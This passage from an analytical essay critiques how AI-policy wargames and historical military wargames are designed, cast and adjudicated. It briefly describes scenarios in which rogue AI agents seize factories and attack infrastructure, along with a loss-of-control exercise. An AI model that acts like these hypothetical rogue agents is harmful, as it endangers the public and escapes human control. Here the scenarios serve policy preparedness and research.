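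The facilitators also blame a lack of imagination, since government players often struggled to invent effective rules. This may reflect who was cast in the role more than how governments behave. The study names no government department among its client groups, although it lists three games under "other". A student who has never drafted a regulation will probably propose familiar ideas, while an official might know of an existing power that the team could use. Separate evidence addresses whether officials actually play differently.

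Real regulators are often late too, and the study cites cars and social media as examples. The designers may well have been right to build lateness into the game. But because they built it in, late regulation in most games is not new evidence that real regulators are late.

### One country with elections

The US team faces an election every two rounds. The facilitator decides the result by rolling a die and considering factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. US players often used their actions to try to win, especially in the turn before a vote. A change of president could also undo agreements with other countries, and the facilitators found a switch from a Democrat to a Republican particularly disruptive.

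In a game of four to six rounds, the American team goes through two or three elections and the Chinese team through none. The study finds China steadier, but the rules guarantee some of that difference. The rule has a basis, since China's leadership is more insulated from voters, but it omits abrupt changes in Chinese policy, such as those that follow a purge or one leader's change of mind. Adding a die roll every two rounds for an upheaval in Beijing would show how much of China's steadiness depends on this omission.

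The finding about Republicans may also reflect when the games were played, since most of the study period fell within Joe Biden's presidency. If games began with the president of the day, the first change of party would normally have been from a Democrat to a Republican, and any existing agreement would have been made under a Democrat. A switch from a Republican to a Democrat might have been just as disruptive, but players would have seen it less often.

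How much a new president changed also depended on who played the part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw wide variation in how players portrayed Republican presidents, and found that even US citizens were not good at switching quickly between presidents of different parties. They interpret the variation as real uncertainty about what such a president would do. It could equally reflect the difficulty of playing a president they would never vote for, with only 30 minutes to switch after two hours as a Democrat. Replacing the US team after an election with players who know the incoming party well would help distinguish between these explanations.

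Gruetzemacher treats the pattern as evidence about the real world. He told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". That may be true, but a game is weak evidence for it when it schedules those changes and has inexperienced players act them out.

### Blocs that nobody asked for

The facilitators present China and its technology company as separate teams, but the players tended to sit at the same table for most of each turn and plan their moves together. The US government usually had to win its companies over with favours such as lighter regulation, and they went behind its back much more often than the Chinese company did with its own government.

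Nobody told the Chinese teams to merge, so their merging looks more like a discovery than the governments' lateness does. The number of roles still makes a merger more likely. When each state has one home company, that company is its obvious partner, whereas with a second Chinese company, Beijing would have to manage a rivalry. The players also arrive with the common Western belief that Chinese companies do what the state wants. That belief has some basis, but two teams of Europeans acting on it are not independent evidence that it is true.

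The facilitators' rulings then add to the gap. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may demand extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. China usually has an easier time. The study calls this an advantage because a single decision-maker can coordinate development and safety, but the facilitators granted that advantage.

Players have formed other alliances when the seats were divided differently. In the early version with eight named characters, Avin and colleagues saw stable coalitions between governments and between the heads of AI labs. Lab heads can ally with each other more easily when each has her own seat than when each is part of a company team. A player-made variant, *agi development role playing game*, adds a team for AI alignment researchers, gives every group secret goals, and makes declaring a winner optional. That last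 change would be useful to test, but the description includes no results.

### Why agreements break

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop top-level AI jointly in only a few games, and they often defected from those agreements. In some of these games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and said how easy cheating would be given the effort that went into verification; usually at least one party cheated.

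That result is compatible with fairly trustworthy players. If each of four teams has an 80 percent chance of complying and they decide independently, at least one will cheat 59 percent of the time. Being asked privately may also give a team the idea of cheating. Officials in a real government would have to propose cheating, argue for it and find people willing to carry it out, whereas a team in the game only has to answer yes.

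The published online game shows how such a collapse can happen. The American players spent several rounds negotiating an agreement under which Washington would police research at Alphabet, Beijing would police research at Tencent, and all safety research would be public. They then learned that companies without players would carry on regardless. Meanwhile, China built up its cyber power and came close to the three-point lead that wins the game. To stop it, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters and the United States responded with nuclear weapons, but China still won the game.

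Several of these steps depend on the game's rules. The Americans broke the agreement because one score was about to end the game, whereas a real government would have had more time to respond. One of them later regretted not realising sooner that another team's victory was better than a loss for everyone, and wished for a version in which all the teams could win together. The written rules don't clearly forbid several winners, but he had thought that either a single team wins or everybody loses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. It isn't strictly zero-sum, because all the teams can lose at once, but players who believe it is will play as if it were.

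The facilitator also affected the ending. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. Listing the attack as China's decision would be accurate but would leave out where the idea came from.

### How careful is China?

Chinese teams assigned talent to safety research, raised the subject with American companies and generally behaved more predictably than American teams. The facilitators judged them at least as diligent about AI safety as the US government, and both governments more responsible than the companies. The importance of this finding is limited because the behavior of players in a game is not evidence of how Beijing would act.

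Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the players in their games came mostly from the United States and Europe, and that many were much more comfortable portraying Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Over the years, players grew more confident in a range of roles, but the researchers caution that confident portrayals may not be accurate. People who came to a game about AI risk are likely to fill the gaps in an unfamiliar role with their own concern about AI risk.

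That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same sort of people cut corners when they played the companies. Players may find it easier to picture a reckless technology firm than a Chinese leader who is reckless about AI, and may imagine a patient technocrat instead. The rules also make patience easier for the Chinese leader, who has no elections to win and whose company follows orders.

A more interesting explanation is that China is behind in the race. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to favour safety rules that slow the leader down, whatever its government thinks about the risk. In the published game, China's player publicly pressed for safe AI while asking the Americans to share technology and quietly building up cyber power. He thought afterwards that his play resembled Chinese diplomacy in some ways but was too calculated, because real Chinese politicians care more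 about keeping their positions at home. If being behind causes the caution, the finding could apply to the real China, but it would also apply to any other country in second place and would disappear if China took the lead.

Chinese teams sometimes used military force, even though the study describes China as relatively rational and consistent in reducing catastrophic risk from AI. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main motive for China's moves against Taiwan, which led to an invasion to seize the island's chip factories. Chinese teams were also more likely to launch a military attack when two American companies raced each other and ignored safety.

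Swapping the United States and China teams between games would be a simple way to check whether the role makes players more careful. If the same people are more careful only when they play China, the role or its rules must be responsible. Giving the China role to people who have studied Chinese government or worked in it would then show how much of the remaining caution comes from Westerners guessing how China would act.

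### The facilitators' own part

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the main weakness of their study is the influence of its three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper. The three say they pushed the game's stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They would like other teams to build and run comparable games to check which patterns still appear when the authors are different.

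The facilitators' views also shifted as they played. They became more worried that an AI race would lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. Both changes are understandable after four years of watching simulated disasters, but the facilitators also rule on whether an attack succeeds and how safe a Chinese system is. A facilitator who has come to expect war may find the next escalation a little more plausible, and then remember it as another example of a race leading to war.

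Players' own accounts are largely missing. The preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), refers to a forthcoming evaluation of participants by Mani and colleagues. The published version describes it as a separate effort using surveys and interviews, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says that papers from its evaluations will appear shortly, but none appears to have come out by December 2026. The evaluation could show whether players changed their minds about AI, and perhaps whether company players thought they were imitating real executives or just trying to win. One American player in the published game admitted that he had kept switching between portraying a plausible administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into government.

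Work since 2024 has extended the method more than it has tested the findings. A Google DeepMind essay, reposted by The Living Library, describes a new game about AI and science. The company designed the game with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising.

The organisers may already hold better evidence than they have published. The 17 completed forms contain ratings of the same 11 themes, so they could be used to calculate how often each theme occurred, at least in the games they cover. In 2023 the designers also added a "policy tree", which sets out options for governing advanced AI much as the technology tree sets out discoveries, but they excluded games with this feature from the study. If governments acted earlier in those games, governments in the other 43 games acted late at least partly because players lacked ideas that a better brief could supply.

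## What does a game miss when a party to the crisis has no player?

Intelligence Rising gives China a team, but its facilitators worry that the players, who are mostly Western, guess at how China would act. RAND's Day After AGI exercises avoid this problem by having no China player. All the players advise the US president, and the organisers script in advance what China, the AI companies and the AI will do. This format is good for studying how one government might think through an emergency, but it is a poor test of whether that government's plan would work, because no player can respond as China, the companies or the AI.

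The series is the largest in the field. By October 2025, Rich Girven, a RAND researcher who works on it, had counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session.

### One government around one table

The four Robot Insurgency sessions, held over two months in 2025, had 50 places in total. Current or former senior officials filled seven, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. Only one session consisted entirely of people with government experience. The results therefore show how people who study or serve the US government think it should deliberate, which may differ from how a real cabinet would.

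The first turn opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. An unknown attacker has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies, and other countries report similar attacks. Smith and colleagues report that every group first tried to work out who was responsible, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

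Once the second turn revealed that AI agents were to blame and were taking control of factories, all four groups wanted to attack the agents and said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They differed more on the domestic response. Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and players in both disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves. In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks that everyone else's plans relied on.

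Smith and colleagues conclude that the United States needs a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. These conclusions hold up fairly well without other players. A government that can't tell who attacked it needs better ways to find out, whatever China does next. Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and a list of what officials wished they had known is useful preparation.

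The agreement on working with China is weaker evidence. All four groups recommended it, but no one in any session could refuse on China's behalf. A group might recommend a military build-up near Taiwan in the first turn, then learn a week later that an AI was to blame and recommend asking Beijing for help. The real Chinese government would have watched American ships approach all week, and might reasonably suspect that the story about a rogue AI was a trick. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so it could not reflect the build-up the group had recommended.

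The games also had no player for the companies involved. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, and players recognised that they would need help from the firms that make and operate them, some of which are foreign. A player representing one of those firms could have asked who would pay for the damage, demanded a court order, or admitted that the company didn't know where half its robots were. The group would then have had to bargain, and its recommendation might have changed.

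Players also wanted a psychological analysis of the rogue AI so that they could guess its intentions and communicate with it. But in this scenario the AI has no known motives and never replies. Because no one played the AI, even good questions could not have revealed anything about its intentions.

RAND's design does have advantages. The real Principals Committee meets without a Chinese official, so China's absence from the discussion is realistic, even if its silence afterwards is not. The sessions are short and need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials. A script also gives every group nearly the same problem. If a live Chinese player had threatened war in one session and offered help in another, the Americans' decisions would be much harder to compare.

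RAND plans to rerun the scenario with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or asking them to criticise a ready-made response plan. That would show whether a new capability makes the Americans' decision easier. But only people playing Americans would still be commenting on any plan for cooperating with China.

### The same gap in other scenarios

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players first hear that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company believes it has already achieved AGI and wants government support. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for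 an understanding with Beijing.

The exercise helps explain that split by showing which belief each recommendation depended on. But the players could not find out whether China would want an understanding, or whether hindering its programme would provoke a confrontation. Each camp could assume the Chinese reaction that suited its case, so the two could finish the session still disagreeing.

How much a missing player matters varies even within one scenario. Players in Viral Uplift, RAND's scenario about AI-designed viruses, gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which are worth having whatever rival governments intend. Shenk and colleagues also report that players' advice depended on where they thought the thresholds for deterrence and escalation lay. Those thresholds depend partly on what the adversary will tolerate, so players who are all American can only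 guess at them.

RAND's European branch ran the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session playing cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the crisis, in which criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that made the model. Officials could not independently assess the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to share, including its own account of the risks, which might be biased.

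The developer had no player, although much of the discussion depended on its choices. A player in that role would have had to decide how much to admit, knowing that an honest answer might lose the company its best customer. The officials could have tried threats, money or a promise of immunity and seen which worked. Instead, they reached the sensible but general conclusion that governments should arrange better access to information in advance.

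The cabinets debated how widely to share intelligence with other countries. The three countries held separate sessions, so each cabinet had to imagine its allies. Linking the sessions would have given each cabinet two real allies to negotiate with.

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, RAND researchers Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used interviews, published research and five exercises to study what business and civil society could do about AI risks. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage these risks in time, and that AI companies are closest to where the risks begin. Insurers and large customers could reward safer developers, while unions could help workers cope with disruption. In a game played only by the Principals Committee, none of these parties can act unless the players tell them to.

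Other organisers have given the adversary a player. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers, including China. The institute's report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), describes the dilemmas but no specific Chinese decision, so readers can't tell from it what changed because China had a player.

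*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gives a clearer example. An AI agent played China in a game about cyberattacks on military logistics. When the American side kept spreading its defences widely, the agent switched to software that nobody was defending, and moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the information used to make decisions. An organiser who scripted China's moves in advance could have included that attack, but could not have known which gap these defenders would leave.

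### Seats with too little to do

The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, shows how adding players for the missing parties can go wrong. About 40 people played its three rounds in Berkeley in spring 2026. Teams of three represented AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, investors (a team called "Capital"), the public and the AI.

In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who attended the Berkeley playtest writes that an earlier version of the game included the European Union. Phoenix dropped that team because, the designer heard, its players had found little to do. The team called "The Public" stayed. It spent two rounds grumbling and worrying, then attempted a coup against the US government, and the game ended before the coup attempt was resolved.

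The game's rules are a simpler explanation for the coup than the idea that fast AI progress will make ordinary people desperate. According to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, every team took the same kinds of action in the same amount of time, and no budget or other resource limited what a team could attempt. Three people who had spent most of an evening with nothing to do could simply announce a coup with one round left. The designer also blames the structure of the game.

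A party without a player does only what the script or the adjudicator has it do, so it is usually too passive and too easy to deal with. Adding a player can cause the opposite error, because someone who came to play will look for something to do in every round, even when the real party would do nothing for years.

The second error grows quickly with the number of rounds. Suppose the real public has a 5 percent chance of doing something drastic in any six-month period. The chance that it does so at least once in three periods is 14 percent. If restless players have a one-in-three chance of trying something drastic in each round, the chance over three rounds is 70 percent. A report on that game would make unrest look like the normal result of an AI race.

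Some rules about how many actions each team takes make the problem of a missing player worse. *Contrary Research Retreat*, a five-team game, requires every team to submit one to three actions per six-month round, so no team can wait. *agi development role playing game* makes actions optional, but it gives every group the same limit of one private and two public actions per three-year round. A government that could pass dozens of laws in that time gets as many moves as a small research community.

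Letting teams pass without penalty would help, as would giving them different numbers of actions or making drastic actions use up more of a team's resources. The Endgame's critic proposes limits on chips, computing power, talent and money, which would at least require the public's players to account for the resources they used to raise an army.

The Endgame also shows that a role needs a clear definition. Its players disagreed about whether the three people on the AI team were playing a conscious superintelligence or human criminals using powerful AI models whose safeguards they had removed. A government should respond very differently to those two threats. If a president negotiates with the AI team as criminals while the team is playing a superintelligence, observers can learn little about either threat from the outcome.

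### What extra seats can reveal

An exercise in Warsaw in September 2025 makes a better case for adding players. An animal-welfare group adapted the AI Futures Project's game to ask whether its movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Nineteen leaders from the movement played four rounds in three hours. Besides governments and AI companies, they represented meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, their funders and the media. The organisers assigned roles based on what each person already knew.

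The story began in January 2029, when China was promoting an AI-managed system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese system in several African regions but failed because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. When European Union regulations blocked the imports, China offered a cage-free version.

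In one game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until American companies developed AGI that could replace the employees, and the US government had them fired. The standard AI game has no farmers or animal charities, so its players would have little reason to think of these events. The strike suggests that workers who can influence an AI company today may lose that power once AI can do their jobs. Readers can judge that argument without relying on the game's outcome.

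Other events look more like the Endgame's coup. One donor, frustrated by slow progress and a government crackdown on charities, tried to assassinate the US president. Individuals do commit such acts, but when only a few people play funders, one violent donor makes the behaviour seem far more common than it is.

The extra roles changed the course of the game much more than its outcome. Both runs of the animal version ended with the United States and China heading towards war and animal welfare pushed aside. Perhaps rivalry between great powers would override every other concern in a real crisis. But the organisers had adapted a game built around an AI race, and people who know that game may expect the race to dominate. Two runs are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

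The organisers said that next time they would make players use more of their actions on animals. That would probably produce more ideas for advocates, which was the purpose of the exercise. It would also make the game useless for judging how much attention governments would give animals in a crisis, because the rules would guarantee that attention.

### When one person stands for millions

The donor and the coup also illustrate a problem that better rules won't solve. A president or a chief executive can make a decision, but "the public" and "funders" are many people who disagree. When one player represents such a group, the group can plan, keep secrets and change course overnight as if it were one person.

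Having a small team play the public doesn't fix this. Suppose one adult in ten would support overthrowing a government that had let AI take people's jobs. If an organiser picked three adults at random for the team, 73 percent of games would have no such supporter. In the rest, supporters would make up at least a third of the team. No team of three could match the true figure of 10 percent, and the people who attend AI exercises are far from a random sample.

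Movements pose the same difficulty. In the AI Futures Project game that Adler joined, one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem. Some people in that ecosystem work at AI companies, and others want those companies to stop. If a real government made a deal with one group, another might denounce it. The player could speak for all of them and keep his word, which made the movement a more reliable ally in the game than it could be in reality.

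The designer who wrote about The Endgame suggests having a large group of spectators act as the public and vote in elections, or having individual players lead particular groups, such as workers or opponents of AI. The designer also suggests letting investors each hold their own money and bet on different companies. These ideas are better than a team of three because they leave room for disagreement, although spectators who chose to attend an AI event may not represent the public. An organiser with some money could instead show the first round's news to a representative sample of voters before the game and give their responses to the adjudicator.

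### Which parties need a seat?

To decide whether a party needs a player, organisers can list two or three things it might realistically do and work out how the other players would respond to each. If the response is always the same, the party's actions can stay scripted. They can also stay scripted if its choice would affect the others but is easy to predict. A player is most valuable when the choice would affect the others and informed people disagree about what it would be.

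By that standard, Robot Insurgency needs a Chinese player. After the first attack, Beijing might share its own data about the attackers, deny involvement and say no more, or put its forces on alert. Each would push the Americans towards a different response, and the players said those responses were incompatible. The maker of FlowGPT also needs a player, since the cabinet's options depended on what the company would reveal.

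An important party doesn't always need its own player. The Endgame's critic considers including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, but suspects that it would be dull to play. It would want to make chips, expand and avoid a Chinese invasion. An adjudicator can handle a party whose wishes are that predictable.

What a game misses by leaving out a party also depends on the scenario. Europe had little to do in an early version of The Endgame, but in the animal exercise Europe's import rules made China change its product. An organiser who copies the list of seats from another game may therefore leave out a party that matters or include one with little to do.

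A rogue AI needs a player because people who want to attack it or negotiate with it need to know how it will respond. A dice roll can decide whether a system is safe, as in Intelligence Rising, but it can't supply the AI's response.

Some parties need a player only part of the time. A China specialist could sit beside RAND's facilitator and speak only when the Americans contact Beijing or do something Beijing would notice. The critic of The Endgame suggests something similar for the AI: its players would mostly watch at first, then gain powers as the companies released better models. Either arrangement gives the other players someone to react to, without giving the part-time players a reason to invent a crisis in every round.

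RAND is unusually well placed to test how much adding a player changes the results, because it can run so many sessions. It could add a player for China to a randomly chosen half of its next Robot Insurgency games, keep everything else the same, and record whether each group still recommends cooperation at the end. If 95 percent of groups recommended it when China was scripted and only half did when a live player represented China, 15 to 20 sessions of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference.

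## What have military games shown about who plays the enemy?

If RAND added a live Chinese player to Robot Insurgency, it would still have to decide who should play the role. A retired American admiral, a scholar of the Chinese Communist Party and a graduate student might each answer the same call from Washington differently. Armed forces have long faced this problem, because they use Red teams to find the weaknesses in a plan before a real enemy does. The UK Ministry of Defence calls a wargame "a process of adversarial challenge and creativity", and wants it to include hostile forces and everything else that could resist a plan.

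Red teams fail mainly by mirror-imaging, which means playing an adversary as if it shared their own side's reasoning and values. Planners make the same mistake outside games. In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the US State Department, argued that threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make its leaders call off the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. He reasoned that Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, now had "an industrial complex to protect". Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how a group of intelligence officers examined the idea for about two weeks and concluded that Hanoi cared more about ruling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and would respond to escalation by escalating too. In a game, a Red player who reasoned like Rostow would have backed down after the first raids, and the plan would have looked sound.

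Mirror-imaging also limits the moves Red thinks of. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said in 1950 that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Evidently none of the players had imagined pilots crashing their planes on purpose. But Japan adopted the tactic only towards the end of the war, so a Japanese officer playing in the 1930s might not have thought of it either.

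A good Red player needs the freedom to carry out her ideas and an adjudicator who lets the consequences stand. Her skill, her freedom, and the adjudication can each decide whether Red wins, and the best-known military examples look rather different when these factors are considered separately.

### Specialists as the enemy

In the 1950s RAND tried to counter mirror-imaging by having specialists on the Soviet Union play its leaders. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued RAND's political games as education, as a way to test a strategy in advance, and as a guide to further research. Specialists are particularly useful for guiding research, because if two of them disagree about how Moscow would answer an American threat, the organisers can study that question further.

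Casting a specialist as the enemy makes the guess about its behavior better informed, but nobody at RAND could ask the Soviet leadership whether the guess was right. People who have read the same sources can also make the same mistakes. Goldhamer and Speier did not treat their own format as settled, and they listed variations in the game's form and content that they thought any thorough exploration should test.

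The Pentagon's SIGMA games applied the political game to Southeast Asia. Its joint staff ran ten between 1962 and 1967, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion among historians and wargame researchers. SIGMA I-64, the first of two games in 1964, ran from 6 to 9 April. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third team played China. Each team had about 15 players, and the game had two moves with free adjudication, according to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. The teams submitted their decisions in writing, and a control team of experts judged the results and updated the scenario.

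Blue bombed North Vietnam, and Red absorbed the damage and kept up the pressure on the South. Ford, who was present, says the game ended without a decision. The Americans could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or start to back out and lose credibility. At the final review, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game. The Pentagon repeated the game in September as SIGMA II-64, this time with some of the government's most senior officials playing, and the outcome was similarly bleak.

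Accounts differ on who played Red. The historian H.R. McMaster, in a passage reproduced in *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), writes that experts on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government and answered limited bombing by sending large numbers of soldiers south. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames and moderated the Hoover Institution panel, named several policy officials as Red players, including William Sullivan, who led the government's working group on Vietnam, and John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, who she thought had played Red in both 1964 games. Her account is hard to reconcile with Ford's recollection that the players in April ranked from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general. The April team may have mixed specialists with officials, but it did not consist only of scholars who knew Hanoi better than the policymakers did.

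Schneider also suggested that both Red and the control team had drawn on a RAND study based on interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. The study found the Viet Cong highly motivated, which would help explain why Red held out. But Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, told the same panel that the findings reached Washington only after Congress had passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in August 1964. The study cannot explain how Red played in April, and it may have come too late to influence the September game.

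Red had little need to play brilliantly in these games, because its main decision was to keep fighting, which the rules allowed. The result depended more on the control team, which had to decide how much bombing North Vietnam could withstand. LeMay was in effect objecting to that judgement. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that critics thought the games gave too little weight to air power, while the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they gave too much to human emotion.

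The finding recurred across the series, although the players, scenarios and rules changed. The Red team of 1962 had already explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years". One stubborn player or one lucky ruling is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but a belief shared by successive control teams could have. Intelligence officers had told the State Department in March 1964 that bombing would fail, and Ford recalls that the intelligence agencies were well represented in the April game. The game and the intelligence reports may therefore have expressed the same opinion. The Pentagon could have tested this by giving the same moves to two control teams, one of them chosen by LeMay.

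The games became famous because later events resembled them. In the games, the bombing campaign began in early spring 1965 and US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February; the real Marines landed on 8 March. These matches are striking, but bombing the North and landing Marines were American decisions. Many of the players in September were helping to make American policy, so the accuracy of those details is better evidence about Blue than about how well anyone played Hanoi.

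The forecast that bombing would not make Hanoi give up depended much more on understanding the enemy, and historians still dispute it. Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution panel that the games mostly tested graduated pressure, in which the United States bombs a little and threatens to bomb more. The military chiefs wanted a heavy blow at the start, and Moyar thinks the intense bombing of 1972, which preceded a peace agreement, supports their view. Elliott argued that bombing had failed to break North Vietnamese morale. The games are good evidence against the strategy that Blue played, but weaker evidence about the one LeMay wanted.

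### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 to test new ways of fighting a fast war. According to its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise involved more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations and combined real troops with computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red forces in a scenario set in the Persian Gulf in 2007.

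Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in 2024, describes a coordinated attack by aircraft, ships and missiles. It says that small boats, fishing vessels and captured freighters "had minimal effects". The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), written soon after the game, also credits his use of conventional forces. In the popular version, he defeated a high-tech fleet with improvised weapons. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) similarly describes an enemy that won in ten minutes by attacking from commercial ships and by other unconventional means.

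Much of Van Riper's skill in playing Red lay in concealment. His forces sent sensitive orders by courier instead of by radio or telephone, and airfield towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. The organisers' staff, who judged his moves, assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. It took detailed briefings to change their minds. Van Riper calls this error mirror-imaging, or expecting an enemy to act as one's own side would, and the staff nearly brought it into the game even though he had avoided it.

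Red was also more than one person. An ambassador played the country's supreme leader, and Van Riper played the general who commanded its southern forces. They hid their intentions from each other, and they wanted Blue to be unsure whether the general was obeying orders or had gone rogue. AI games that have one player represent all of China rule out this kind of uncertainty.

Blue gave the general until 27 July to meet eight demands. The general had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed his attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue didn't react. When more American amphibious ships entered the Gulf early the next morning, he decided to strike first. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts Blue's losses at 19 ships.

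The organisers counted four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they reached this figure by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. The higher count came from a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience, who judged the damage from the hits that the simulation recorded. Analysts then found that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed all hits from those missiles, the total fell by only one ship. Red still won after this correction, though the result depended on how well the simulation handled the remaining missiles.

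The starting position helped both sides. The organisers did not let Red attack during the 17 days when the American fleet sailed into the Gulf, so Red could not lay mines or fire on ships at the entrance. But the fleet began the exercise in a narrow sea within range of Red's missiles, a position a cautious admiral might have avoided.

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to his chief of staff. The organisers told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to shut down any that survived. They refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded, saying it didn't suit his character's "persona". Van Riper replied that this willingness was part of the character's official profile. On 5 August Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, so the organisers had Red surrender two of them.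 Blue also could not find Van Riper's general, so the organisers scripted the general's location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

The reset has a reasonable defence. Zenko reports that General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had real troops waiting to practise a forced landing and could use them for only 36 hours. If the fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of people would have missed the event they had come for. Van Riper reproduces messages that support Kernan, including one explaining that a "real world event" was driving the simulation. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) accepts that an exercise of this size needed some scripting, but asks why Kernan had said otherwise at the start.

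The organisers were justified in restoring the fleet, because they needed to use the troops, but not in treating what followed as a contest. They could have recorded Red's win as the result of the first game and then run the landings as a separate rehearsal. In its final report, Joint Forces Command admitted that it had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", yet it also called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". A surrender that the organisers ordered is not evidence of whether those concepts would defeat an enemy.

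Van Riper had a stake in the dispute, and he labels his own evaluations subjective. But he rates many of the restrictions as minor and includes the correction that reduced his own score. His main objection, that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and win, agrees with what the command conceded.

### The Midway rehearsal

Japan's navy rehearsed its attack on Midway Island in a war game aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the battle. Accounts of the game usually present it as an example of arrogance. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* says the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, and that the umpire ruled the move "impossible" and reversed the Japanese losses.

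The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives a more complicated account. After the American side found the Japanese aircraft carriers, its player sent bombers from the island to attack them. An umpire rolled two dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* was still sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operation.

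In the real battle, dive bombers from American carriers sank both ships, while the large bombers that flew from Midway dropped dozens of bombs and hit nothing. Ugaki's three hits were closer to what happened than the umpire's nine. If the umpire simply counted the total on the dice as hits, the rules could never have produced fewer than two, so they overstated the bombers' effectiveness even before Ugaki intervened.

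He may still have been right for a bad reason. According to the story, he doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves. A better adjudicator could have reduced the number of hits and still asked what would happen if more effective aircraft found the carriers in the same position, making use of the player's move without depending on the dice.

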